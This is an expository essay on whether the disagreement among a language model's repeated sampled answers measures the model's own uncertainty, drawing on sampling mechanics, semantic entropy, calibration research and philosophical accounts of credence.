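# Is the spread of a language model's sampled answers its own uncertainty?

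## What the network computes and what repeated sampling adds

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software around the network turns its predictions into written answers, usually making a random choice at each step, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. Researchers ask a model one question many times, measure how much the answers disagree, and report the disagreement as the model's uncertainty.

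Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on one mutant form of a protein called KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, given the same prompt, sometimes correctly names the drug's target as G12C and sometimes wrongly names it as G12D. Suppose a researcher asks the question ten times and gets G12C seven times. She wants to report that the model is 70 percent confident, or at least that it is unsure. The network did compute the probabilities behind all ten answers. But she chose the temperature (a setting that makes the random choices more or less varied), the number of samples, and counting as the way to combine the answers. Different choices might have produced a different figure from the same network. Whether the 70 percent belongs to the model depends on what the network computes and what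 the sampling adds.

### From scores to a token

The network works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024) describe how it processes them in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Each input token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks then refines the vectors until they reflect how the tokens relate to one another, and a last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. One run from input text to logits is called a forward pass.

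A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities. For token i with logit ℓᵢ,

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the same order, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution. Values of T below 1 sharpen it, values above 1 flatten it, and T = 1 leaves the logits as they are.

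For example, a question might have three possible answers, A, B and C, each one token long, with logits of 2.00, 1.31 and 0.21 and every other token's logit too low to matter. At T = 1, the exponentials of the three logits are 7.39, 3.71 and 1.23. Dividing each by their sum, 12.33, gives probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Nothing random has happened so far. A separate routine, the sampler, may first discard the unlikely tokens (truncation), and then picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. In Keeling and Street's example, the input is "Who directed Fight Club?", and the first draw might be "David" and the second "Fincher". The process repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

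In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) call current models stateless because they keep no memory of earlier runs. Each new attempt at the same question starts from the prompt alone, so researchers can treat repeated answers as separate draws from one distribution.

### From tokens to answers

Most answers run to more than one token, so the next-token distribution does not directly give the probability of an answer. The chain rule of probability fills the gap. If x is the prompt and a response s consists of tokens s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, then

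p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

If "David" has probability 0.7 as the first token and "Fincher" has probability 0.9 after "David", the sequence "David Fincher" has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Each of the two factors comes from a separate forward pass.

This still gives the probability of one exact string, and people rarely care about strings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore add up the probabilities of all the responses that share a meaning:

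P(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), over every response s that gives the answer a

These sums, one for each distinct answer, make up the answer distribution. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the sum for a also covers every line of reasoning that ends in a. Two models can spread probability over strings in similar ways and still have very different answer distributions. Kuhn and colleagues compare a model that splits its probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 among "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with one that splits it the same way among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". Probability is spread equally widely over strings in both models, but the second gives the answer Paris a total probability of 0.9.

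The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings completely determine the answer distribution, whether or not anyone samples from it. But no single forward pass computes it. A forward pass gives the probabilities for the next token after one particular text, while the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the full responses that give that answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of twenty tokens, so nearly all possible responses will never be generated.

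Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) write the answer distribution as the same kind of sum in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They observe that an image classifier outputs its confidence in "cat" as a number, whereas a language model does not explicitly output its confidence in "Paris" as an answer. The researcher therefore has to estimate it, usually by drawing many responses and counting. When a single token settles the question, as in a multiple-choice item answered with one letter, the next-token distribution is the answer distribution, and one pass gives all of it. The A, B and C example is of this kind, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but most questions that people ask are not.

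### What the noise supplies

The lottery needs randomness from somewhere, and a piece of mathematics called the Gumbel-max method shows exactly where it enters. Instead of computing probabilities and spinning a weighted wheel, the sampler draws a random number gᵢ for every token from a fixed bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution. It adds each number to that token's logit and takes the token with the largest total:

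chosen token = the i for which ℓᵢ + gᵢ is largest

In the running example, noise values of 0.10, 1.20 and −0.40 give totals of 2.10, 2.51 and −0.19 for A, B and C, so the answer is B. With the same logits, fresh noise of 0.40, 0.20 and 1.00 gives totals of 2.40, 1.51 and 1.21, so the answer is A. Over many repetitions, the answer is A in 60 percent of draws, B in 30 percent and C in 10 percent, matching the softmax probabilities.

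A short calculation shows that the two procedures agree. A standard Gumbel value falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Token i has the highest total, x, if its noise equals x − ℓᵢ and the noise of every other token j is below x − ℓⱼ. Multiplying the density for token i's noise by the probabilities for the other tokens and integrating over all x gives exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), which is softmax at T = 1.

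According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most current inference engines (the programs that run trained models), including the widely used vLLM, draw tokens by Gumbel-max because it suits graphics processors. At a temperature T other than 1, the version the paper describes multiplies the noise by T instead of dividing the logits by T, which selects the same token. *FlashSampling* (2026) presents an implementation that makes exact draws without computing the softmax or the sum in its denominator. Such a system never explicitly computes even the next-token probabilities, although the logits determine them.

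The method separates the network's part in a draw from the sampler's. In Chatzi and colleagues' causal diagram, the network's architecture and weights determine the function from text to token distribution, while the sampler applies another function to that distribution and to a noise value from outside. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that the text is deterministic once the noise is given, so all the randomness in the string comes from the noise. One can also save the noise and reuse it, as McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) do with student essays in *Gumbel Machine*. They work out noise values that would have led a model to write a given essay, change the prompt to ask for a better score, and replay the same noise so that the new version stays close to the old.

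Ravfogel and colleagues caution that Gumbel-max is only one way to separate the network's computation from the noise used in sampling. Other samplers can produce the same token probabilities but turn the same noise into a different token. So it makes no sense to ask which token "the model itself" would have chosen under particular noise without first specifying the sampler. Whichever sampler is used, the network computes the logits, and the sampler needs randomness that they do not contain.

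Rounding in computer arithmetic also adds a smaller, unintended source of variation. The order of additions can depend on what else a server is processing, so the rounding errors, and therefore the logits, differ very slightly from run to run. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, separate this from deliberate sampling. In their example, a model writing a recipe gives "eggs" probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can swap the two, and then even a sampler that always takes the top token will write a different recipe. Karvonen and colleagues report a test in which 1,000 runs of the model Qwen-3-235B on one input, always taking the top token, gave 80 different outputs. They also found that when two parties shared the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Rounding matters to anyone who needs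 exact reproduction, but in an ordinary sampling study most of the variation is likely to come from deliberate sampling.

That noise affects how often sampled answers disagree. In the running example, two draws agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 if their noise is separate and always agree if they share it, though each draw on its own still gives A with probability 0.6. *Waste Not, Want Not* (De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) uses this property to make models more consistent. It pairs 300 questions with paraphrases and lets both members of a pair share noise in a suitably recycled form. For the base version of Llama 3, this raised the average similarity between paired answers from about 71 to about 80 on a scale of embedding similarity, without changing the probability of any individual response. Disagreement among draws, sometimes called sampling dispersion, therefore depends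 on the noise as well as the logits, and it tracks the answer distribution only if the noise is fresh for each draw.

### Putting a number on the spread

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. For answers with probabilities P(a), it equals −Σ P(a) ln P(a), in units called nats. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.90 nats. Three equally likely answers would give 1.10. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is about 2.5 for the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 distribution.

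Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, is the entropy of the answer distribution after responses with the same meaning have gone into one group. Estimating it takes three steps:

1. Draw a number of responses to the same prompt.
2. Group the responses that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two responses together when each implies the other, in the judgement of a smaller language model.
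3. Give each group a probability and compute the entropy over the groups.

In the Paris comparison, grouping lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. The researcher chooses how finely to group the responses. If the software exposes token probabilities, the last step can use the sum of the probabilities of the responses in each group. Otherwise, it can use each group's share of the draws, a variant that *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls discrete semantic entropy. Both versions give an estimate. If ten draws from the running example fell seven, two and one, the result would be 0.80 nats, against 0.90 for the distribution they came from.

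An entropy of 0.90 would be high for a current model on a plain question. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) wrote 175 short, clear questions and sampled OpenAI and Anthropic models 20 times on each. They had another model group responses together if one agent could sincerely endorse both. The entropy over the groups averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 effective positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 responses took the same position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The questions were built to leave little room for legitimate variation, and the grouping rule separates only incompatible responses, so the result is weak evidence about harder or vaguer questions.

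Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right, so 70 percent of the answers that get a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. In the sampling literature, the confidence is often the probability of the most likely answer, which is 0.6 in the running example. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For semantic entropy, a lower score is better. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Using ten draws per question, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

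A score can be well calibrated or good at telling good answers from bad without being both. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the simplest case. If a model gets 60 percent of a test right, a score of 0.6 for every question is perfectly calibrated on that test but useless for telling good answers from bad.

Recalibration adjusts confidence after training, using questions whose correct answers are known. If answers given 0.8 confidence are right 60 percent of the time, their adjusted score becomes 0.6. Semantic entropy is computed from sampled answers without an answer key, so it can seem like the model's own figure, while a recalibrated score can seem like somebody else's correction.

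### Two readings and two questions

On one reading, sampling estimates an answer distribution that the model already fixes, just as an opinion poll estimates a share of voters that existed before the poll. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) takes this view when it measures a model's "intrinsic uncertainty" by the likelihood of conflicting answers under repeated sampling. *Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches a similar position without sampling. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1, and the paper tries out a definition on which a model's credence is the summed probability of all the sequences that would express assent. Those probabilities are attractive because they come from the model's internals.

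On the other reading, the sampling procedure helps create the quantity. Voters have opinions before a pollster calls, but a model's answers do not exist until they are sampled using random noise, and their long-run frequencies depend on the temperature and truncation. Keeling and Street argue that any credences a model has should be encoded in its weights, whereas the frequencies of its answers depend partly on settings the user picks. Changing those settings would change the 0.90 nats in the running example.

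Part of the disagreement is about the word "model". Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, define a language model as a trained network together with a sampling algorithm, so the answer distribution belongs to the model by definition. But this makes the sampling algorithm part of the model even when a researcher has only just configured it. If "model" means the network alone, it takes an argument to show that the distribution belongs to it. A decent starting point is that the sampling noise has the same standard distribution for every question and carries no information about any of them, so when one prompt yields 0.90 nats and another 0.06 at identical settings, the difference must come from the logits. This supports the revealing view for comparisons between prompts, but supports it much more weakly for the absolute figure on a single prompt.

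Even if the figure belongs to the model's output distribution, that distribution may not express uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues write c for the model's credence that an answer is correct and g for the probability that sampling produces it. The randomness in g comes from drawing tokens, not from ignorance of the facts, so the definitions don't make g equal to c. Equality is an extra assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness and describe as the usually unspoken premise of work that infers uncertainty from repeated answers.

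The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Ilia and Aziz use the question "What is a date?", to which a fruit, a day on the calendar and an evening out are all good answers. A model that spreads its probability over them has high semantic entropy but has made no mistake. Graham and colleagues name indifference as another cause of variation. Researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, and the choices varied between samples. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so at least some of the earlier variation may have come from being forced to name a country.

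Agreement among sampled answers can also mislead. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and they say it does not help with errors a model has learned from bad training data. A model that had wrongly learned that sotorasib targets G12D would give that answer ten times out of ten, with a semantic entropy of zero.

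## Standards for calling an uncertainty the model's own

The researcher who got G12C in seven of ten samples knows how she produced the 70 percent figure, but to call it the model's own uncertainty, she also needs to know what it takes to have a degree of belief. Philosophers have developed three main accounts of this for people, and each leads to a different conclusion about her ten samples.

### Three accounts of credence

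On the most familiar account, a credence is a real state inside the agent that combines with desires to cause behaviour. Someone who is 90 percent sure of rain takes an umbrella partly because of that state. If a language model has credences in this sense, some state in the network plays the same causal role. Answer frequencies are then at best an effect of that state, and the researcher has to show both that the state exists and that the frequencies vary with it.

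In 1926, Frank Ramsey roughly defined a degree of belief, or credence, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Icard, *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*). Leonard Savage gave the idea a full mathematical form in 1954. Suppose a person ranks every act open to her, where the outcome of each act depends on how the world turns out, and her ranking obeys certain rules of consistency. For instance, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. Savage proved that exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of how much she values each outcome, then represents her as always choosing the act with the best expected result. On this account, those probabilities are her credences, regardless of the mental process behind her choices.

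Counting answers is a poor way to find a credence of this kind. Someone who is 70 percent sure that sotorasib targets G12C, and only wants to be right, should answer G12C every time, because any other answer is less likely to be right. A 70–30 split over identical choices looks more like inconsistency than a credence of 0.7. The natural method is to offer bets. To learn whether a person thinks P more likely than Q, one can let her choose between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that this method works for language models. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

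In the 1970s, David Lewis and Donald Davidson held that an interpreter should ascribe to an agent the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything it does, starting from the charitable assumption that the agent is right about most obvious things. On this account, ten sampled answers are a small part of the evidence. If the model names G12C in seven of them but relies on G12C whenever a decision depends on it, the interpreter may do better to ascribe near-certainty and treat the other three answers as noise.

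### What researchers mean and what they can show

Keeling and Street ask which of these accounts researchers have in mind when they report a model's confidence. They conclude, partly by elimination, that most mean a real inner state. Researchers ascribe confidence about films and physics, not just about which token comes next, which counts against reading "the model is 75 percent confident" as shorthand for a next-token probability. Many also say that they want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence to report, which counts against reading the number as only a useful signal that engineers have tuned to match accuracy.

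The choice-based account does not fit researchers' practice either. They rarely offer a pattern of consistent choices as evidence, and some value the numbers as insight into a model's processing, which a mathematical construct that causes nothing could not provide. One team compares two models to two students who pick the same exam answer but differ in how sure they are. The comparison holds only if computers and brains can have the same kind of mental state, which many philosophers of mind accept and others dispute.

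Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have such states. They set aside models' reports about themselves, since developers train models to reproduce human language. A better argument is that if a model can navigate a simulated space and then describe it, degrees of belief about the space may best explain that ability. But learned statistical patterns in language might explain it too. Researchers have also trained probes, small separate classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones at better than chance. Their success shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the information works as a belief, since a desire that happened to go along with truth would produce the same result. It also doesn't show that the network represents degrees of belief.

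Herrmann and Levinstein give a reason for caution about probes in particular. They tested probes that scored over 80 percent on simple factual sentences. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some further training on negations. The probes were evidently detecting some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

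Newer work gives the inner-state account more support. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to decline to answer. The lower the probability in the first round, the more often the model declined in the second. This probability had about ten times as large an effect on declining as the question's difficulty or subject matter.

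The team tested for causation in Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could edit. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to declining and 25 on which it barely did, and computed the difference in average internal activity between the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions lowered the rate of declining to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5 percent.

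Keeling and Street had no evidence this direct, but the result is still open to doubt. The team built the edit from the difference between answering and declining, so it may have changed the model's willingness to answer as well as its confidence. By the team's own analysis, about two thirds of the effect came through a shift of probability from the fifth option, which the model chooses when it declines, to the other four. Taking probability away from that option reduces declining almost by definition. The first experiment avoids this problem because it measured confidence before the model could decline.

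When Kumaran and colleagues separately asked the models how confident they were, the replies helped predict whether the models would decline to answer, even after the team accounted for the output probabilities. The models' internal activity just before the answer carried more information than either measure. So even if a model has something like a credence, the probabilities behind its sampled answers may reveal only part of it.

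### Probability as a propensity to sample

None of the accounts so far makes the frequency of sampled answers a credence in itself. Icard's Sampling Hypothesis comes close, though he proposed it for human minds. He supposes that people carry internal generative models, which are processes that produce possible instances of a thing, such as a room or tomorrow's weather. A person's subjective probability for an event is then the propensity of the relevant model to produce that event when it runs. Icard does not claim that every credence works this way, or that other notions of subjective probability are useless. He sets three conditions that anything must meet to count as a subjective probability:

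- It captures how plausible the possibilities look from the agent's own point of view.
- It responds in some way to evidence.
- It combines with what the agent wants to guide the agent's choices.

His main example is a Boltzmann machine, a simple network of units that are either on or off, with a weight on each connection. Five units stand for things a room might contain: a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Positive weights link things that tend to occur together, such as stoves and sinks, and negative weights link things that do not, such as stoves and chairs. At each step the machine picks a unit at random and switches it on with probability

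1 / (1 + exp(−net))

where net is the sum of the weights between that unit and the units now on. A net input of 1.1 gives a probability of 0.75, and −1.1 gives 0.25. After enough steps, the pattern of on and off units is a random draw from a fixed distribution over the 32 possible rooms.

To find out what else is in rooms with a window and a lamp, one holds those two units on and lets the others run. With Icard's weights, a chair appears in 81 percent of such rooms, but in only 24 percent of rooms with a stove and a sink. No unit or weight stores the number 0.81. The ten weights implicitly determine all 80 conditional probabilities one might ask about, and the usual way to find them is to run the machine. A language model's answer distribution is implicit in much the same way, although the model does compute a score for every possible next token.

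A propensity affects what an agent does only if the agent has some way of using it. Icard's Decision Rule A applies when an agent must say which of several hypotheses is true. The agent draws R samples from its generative model and reports the hypothesis that came up most often, breaking ties at random. In the running example, with answers A, B and C at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent that draws one sample reports A 60 percent of the time. With two samples it still reports A 60 percent of the time, because breaking a tie at random does no better than a single draw. With three the figure rises to about 68 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as R grows. Decision Rule B extends the idea to choices with different stakes. The agent adds up how well each action would turn out across the R samples and takes the action with the highest total.

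Some human behaviour fits Rule A with a small R. When one event occurs on 70 percent of trials, about 70 percent of people predict it, although everyone would do better by always predicting it. Icard cites a review of several decades of such experiments in which people behaved as if they drew more samples when more was at stake. This weakens the objection from Savage's account. If each sample takes time and effort, an agent may sensibly stop at one, and its repeated answers will then split 70–30.

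Icard also reports cases that do not fit. If five sides of a die are red and one is green, people asked to guess a single toss pick red, rather than picking green one time in six. Also, not every propensity to imagine something expresses uncertainty. A hiker who sees a snake may immediately think of a deadly bite, far more often than such bites occur. Icard is inclined to count this as part of the hiker's uncertainty because it governs what the hiker does. But if the hiker kept picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare's sonnets and this affected nothing, calling that a credence would be odd.

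### Who draws the samples and who uses them

In Icard's account, one agent holds the generative model, draws the samples and acts on them. In the sotorasib study, the researcher draws the samples and acts on them. The 70 percent figure exists only in her notes, and nothing the language model does depends on it.

An ordinary chatbot does act on a single sample. It draws one response and shows it to the user, which is Decision Rule A with R = 1, so its propensity to output G12D determines how often users read G12D. This propensity guides action only in a weak sense, since a loaded die also shows its faces at fixed rates. We would expect an agent with a credence of 0.7 to do more with it, such as look up the drug or warn the user.

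Icard describes a choice that separates agents who decide by sampling from agents who weigh probabilities in some other way. There are two hypotheses and three actions. The safe action has a payoff of slightly less than 1 whichever hypothesis is true. Each of the other two has a payoff of 2 if its own hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. At least half of any batch of samples favours one of the hypotheses, so the matching gamble averages at least 1 per sample and beats the safe action. An agent following Decision Rule B therefore never takes the safe action. But an agent that computes the expected payoffs and then chooses by softmax will take it almost a third of the time when the hypotheses are equally likely. A language model that regularly took the safe action would be handling its uncertainty by some means other than drawing samples and counting them.

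Some deployed systems draw several responses to a question and return the majority answer, or pass the question to a person when the responses disagree. These systems give defenders of sampling a good reply to the complaint that only the experimenter uses the tally. The tally guides what happens next, so the systems meet Icard's third condition in a plain sense. But the network only computes scores, while other software draws the responses, compares and counts them, and acts on the count. If use turns a propensity into a credence, the credence seems to belong to the whole system.

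A whole deployed system can have an uncertainty of its own, just as a person's credences belong to the person and not to a patch of brain tissue. On Icard's account, the noise and the decision rule are parts of the person too. But a deployed system's parts and settings are easy to change. An engineer can replace the vote counter in an afternoon. If a single token settles the answer and she halves the temperature, the system's propensity to say G12C rises from 0.70 to 0.84, although it has learned nothing about cancer drugs. This fits poorly with the condition that a subjective probability should respond to evidence. A researcher who reports the figure should therefore say that the uncertainty belongs only to that system with those settings. It does not become the network's uncertainty just because a program around the network uses it.

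### An agent that corrects its own tally

A rule for turning samples into a number need not come from outside. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people have one of their own. Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw a ball at a coconut on a stick. Someone wonders how likely she is to hit it, imagines one throw, and sees it hit. The raw frequency is one out of one, which would make her certain. Zhu and his co-authors suggest that people temper such extremes by mixing in a general expectation about probabilities. If S of N imagined throws succeed, the estimate is

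(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the general expectation. With β = 1, one hit out of one gives 2/3 instead of certainty. For the sotorasib answers, seven out of ten would become 0.67, and ten out of ten would become 0.92.

The correction makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average, as long as β roughly suits the world, but it also makes them somewhat less consistent. In the same imagined throw, the ball hits the coconut and knocks it off. From that throw, the thrower estimates a probability of 2/3 for a hit that knocks the coconut off and 1/3 for a hit that does not. These should add up to her estimate for a hit of either kind, but they add up to 1 and that estimate is only 2/3.

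Real judgements show inconsistencies of this sort. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues asked people for the chances of combinations of English weather, such as icy and frosty. Based on average judgements, the Bayesian Sampler best explained the answers of 40 of 59 people in one experiment and 52 of 84 in the other. In its main rival, people use raw frequencies but misremember some cases, which also pulls estimates towards one half. When the researchers fitted the full spread of each person's answers and allowed for larger mental samples, the rival did as well or better. The evidence for some internal pull towards one half is therefore firmer than the evidence for the Bayesian Sampler's explanation of it.

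A person who uses the formula to correct her own imagined throws produces her own estimate, but a researcher who applies the same formula to ten responses from a model adds a step that the model did not take. To show that the corrected figure is the model's, the researcher would need evidence that the model makes a similar correction itself.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) made an early attempt to find such evidence in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of events and of their combinations, repeating each question five times at a temperature of 1. The judgements broke the rules of probability much as human judgements do, and they varied most when they were near one half. Zhu and Griffiths proposed that something like the Bayesian Sampler produced these judgements. The evidence is now weak because the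 models are old, any number confined between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near the ends, and no one observed the models drawing internal samples.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether the judgements of seven frontier models obey the law of total probability, by which an event's probability equals the average of its probabilities under all possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. Lasting incoherence was specific to particular questions and tended to occur with wrong answers. A single all-purpose correction would not obviously produce this pattern.

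Coherence is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, a uniform format across subjects, and use by the model in working out what to say. Sampling guarantees one kind of coherence, because the shares of the different answers to one prompt always add up to 1, whether or not they reflect a belief. Agreement between answers to different prompts is not guaranteed, so it is better evidence that the answers have a common source.

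### One degree of belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) base an experiment on the interpreter's account. They test whether a single number inferred from some of a model's responses to a case predicts its responses to other prompts about the same case.

The experiment used three kinds of case: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each of 500 cases of each kind, the model answered 16 prompts once each at a temperature of 1. Three prompts asked for a probability in some form, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets. For example, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 20 percent,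 another treated a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet at four to one. Anyone who wants the best expected result would make the same decision in all three.

The analysis assumes that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the responses are related only through z. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes is

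logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ above zero

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants fitted for each prompt. A higher degree of belief must therefore always make a yes more likely. The restriction matters, because with enough freedom a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

The scheme worked well for the most capable models. When z was estimated from the probability reports and used to predict the decisions, or the reverse, it put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. It accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the responses, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the results. The predictions were also accurate for kinds of decision and subjects not used in the fitting. Results were much worse for weaker models. Many of them acted only at higher confidence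 when the same decision was presented as a bet, an effect largely absent from the strongest models.

This is good evidence, on the interpreter's account, that capable models have degrees of belief, at least about yes-or-no matters of this sort. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether an inner state corresponds to z. Their results don't justify counting repeated answers, because z comes from one response to each of many different prompts, not from many responses to one prompt, but they do provide something to compare a count with. For the best models, the response to a single direct request for a probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other responses together. A researcher who gets the same answer seven times out of ten could ask the model for its probability, offer it a few bets, and check whether its responses imply a probability near 0.7.

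The same study makes it harder to say whether an uncertainty is the model's own. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, meaning a set of weights, from an instance, meaning those weights together with a particular text. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between passages, and so between instances.

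A split among sampled answers need not mean that any run was unsure when it answered. Suppose half the runs reasoned their way to a confident answer of G12C and the other half to a confident answer of G12D. The answers would be evenly split, but the uncertainty would belong to the model before it reasoned, not to any run afterwards.

### Four tests

The accounts disagree about what a credence is, but together they suggest four tests for any measured uncertainty. A measurement can pass some and fail others, and what a researcher may claim about it depends on which ones it passes.

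1. Do the weights and the prompt fix the number? The share of G12C in ten draws also depends on chance and on the sampling settings. Its long-run share removes the chance but keeps the settings, so anyone who credits it to the network must explain why one choice of settings has a better claim than the rest. For a whole deployed system, the settings count as part of the owner.

2. Is the number free of outside information about the right answers? Training also draws on correct information, but that is how the model came to know anything. The test concerns what someone adds afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities using 1,000 separate questions with known answers. The rescaling did not change which questions came out as more certain than others, so that ordering is still the model's. But they also found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence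 of about 77 percent, and that level depends on the answer key. The Bayesian Sampler's correction with β = 1 passes, since it treats every question alike and needs no key.

3. Does the system use the number? A tally in a researcher's notes fails. A majority vote passes for the system that takes the vote, but not for the network inside it. For the network itself, the best evidence is of the kind that Kumaran and colleagues gathered, in which a measure of confidence predicts what the model does next and editing the internal activity behind it changes the behaviour.

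4. Does the number concern the world, and not just wording? Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe one state of affairs, so a measure of belief should give both the same value. Grouping answers by meaning helps but does not settle the matter, as the question "What is a date?" showed. A stricter check is to reword the question and offer decisions that depend on the answer. If 70 percent is a degree of belief about sotorasib, it should survive the rewording and show in the decisions.

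## Setting the temperature and the token cut-offs

The researcher has to choose a temperature before she samples any answers about sotorasib. Most people choose a temperature for its effect on style. Keeling and Street give the example of a model continuing "The cat sat on the". At a low temperature it nearly always produces a predictable word such as "mat" or "chair", while at a high one it sometimes produces "train" or "pear" too. The researcher's measure of uncertainty also depends on the temperature, because she gets it by repeated sampling.

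Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising the T = 1 probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1, as Mattei and Loureiro show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). In the running example, halving the temperature squares the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Doubling the temperature takes square roots instead of squares before rescaling.

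| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

The researcher could report any figure for A from just over one third to just under 1 by choosing the temperature. She would need a temperature of about 0.31 to get 90 percent. Differences between questions show up only at intermediate temperatures, because nearly every question gets an entropy of zero when the temperature is close to zero, and every token becomes about equally likely, whatever the question, when it is very high.

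Mattei and Loureiro prove that when the answer is a single token, its entropy never falls as the temperature rises, and that the same is true of most other reasonable measures of spread. But temperature can change which of two questions has the higher entropy, so even a researcher who only wants to know which one the model is less sure about can get opposite results at different temperatures. Compare the running example with a question that has only two possible answers, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. At T = 1 the running example has the higher entropy, 0.90 against 0.69. At T = 0.5 it has the lower, 0.59 against 0.67, because squaring the probabilities nearly eliminates its third answer and widens the gap between the first two, while the other question's two answers stay fairly close.

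### The argument from an outside setting

Keeling and Street object to reading credences off repeated answers because the share of samples giving each answer depends on the temperature. The user's choice of temperature has nothing to do with what the model believes, so shares that change with it cannot reliably indicate credences encoded in the weights.

The argument also applies without repeated sampling. A researcher could ask a model whether the statement "Fincher directed Fight Club" is true or false and read the probability of "True" directly from the output. That probability still depends on the temperature T, because it is computed with a softmax that includes T.

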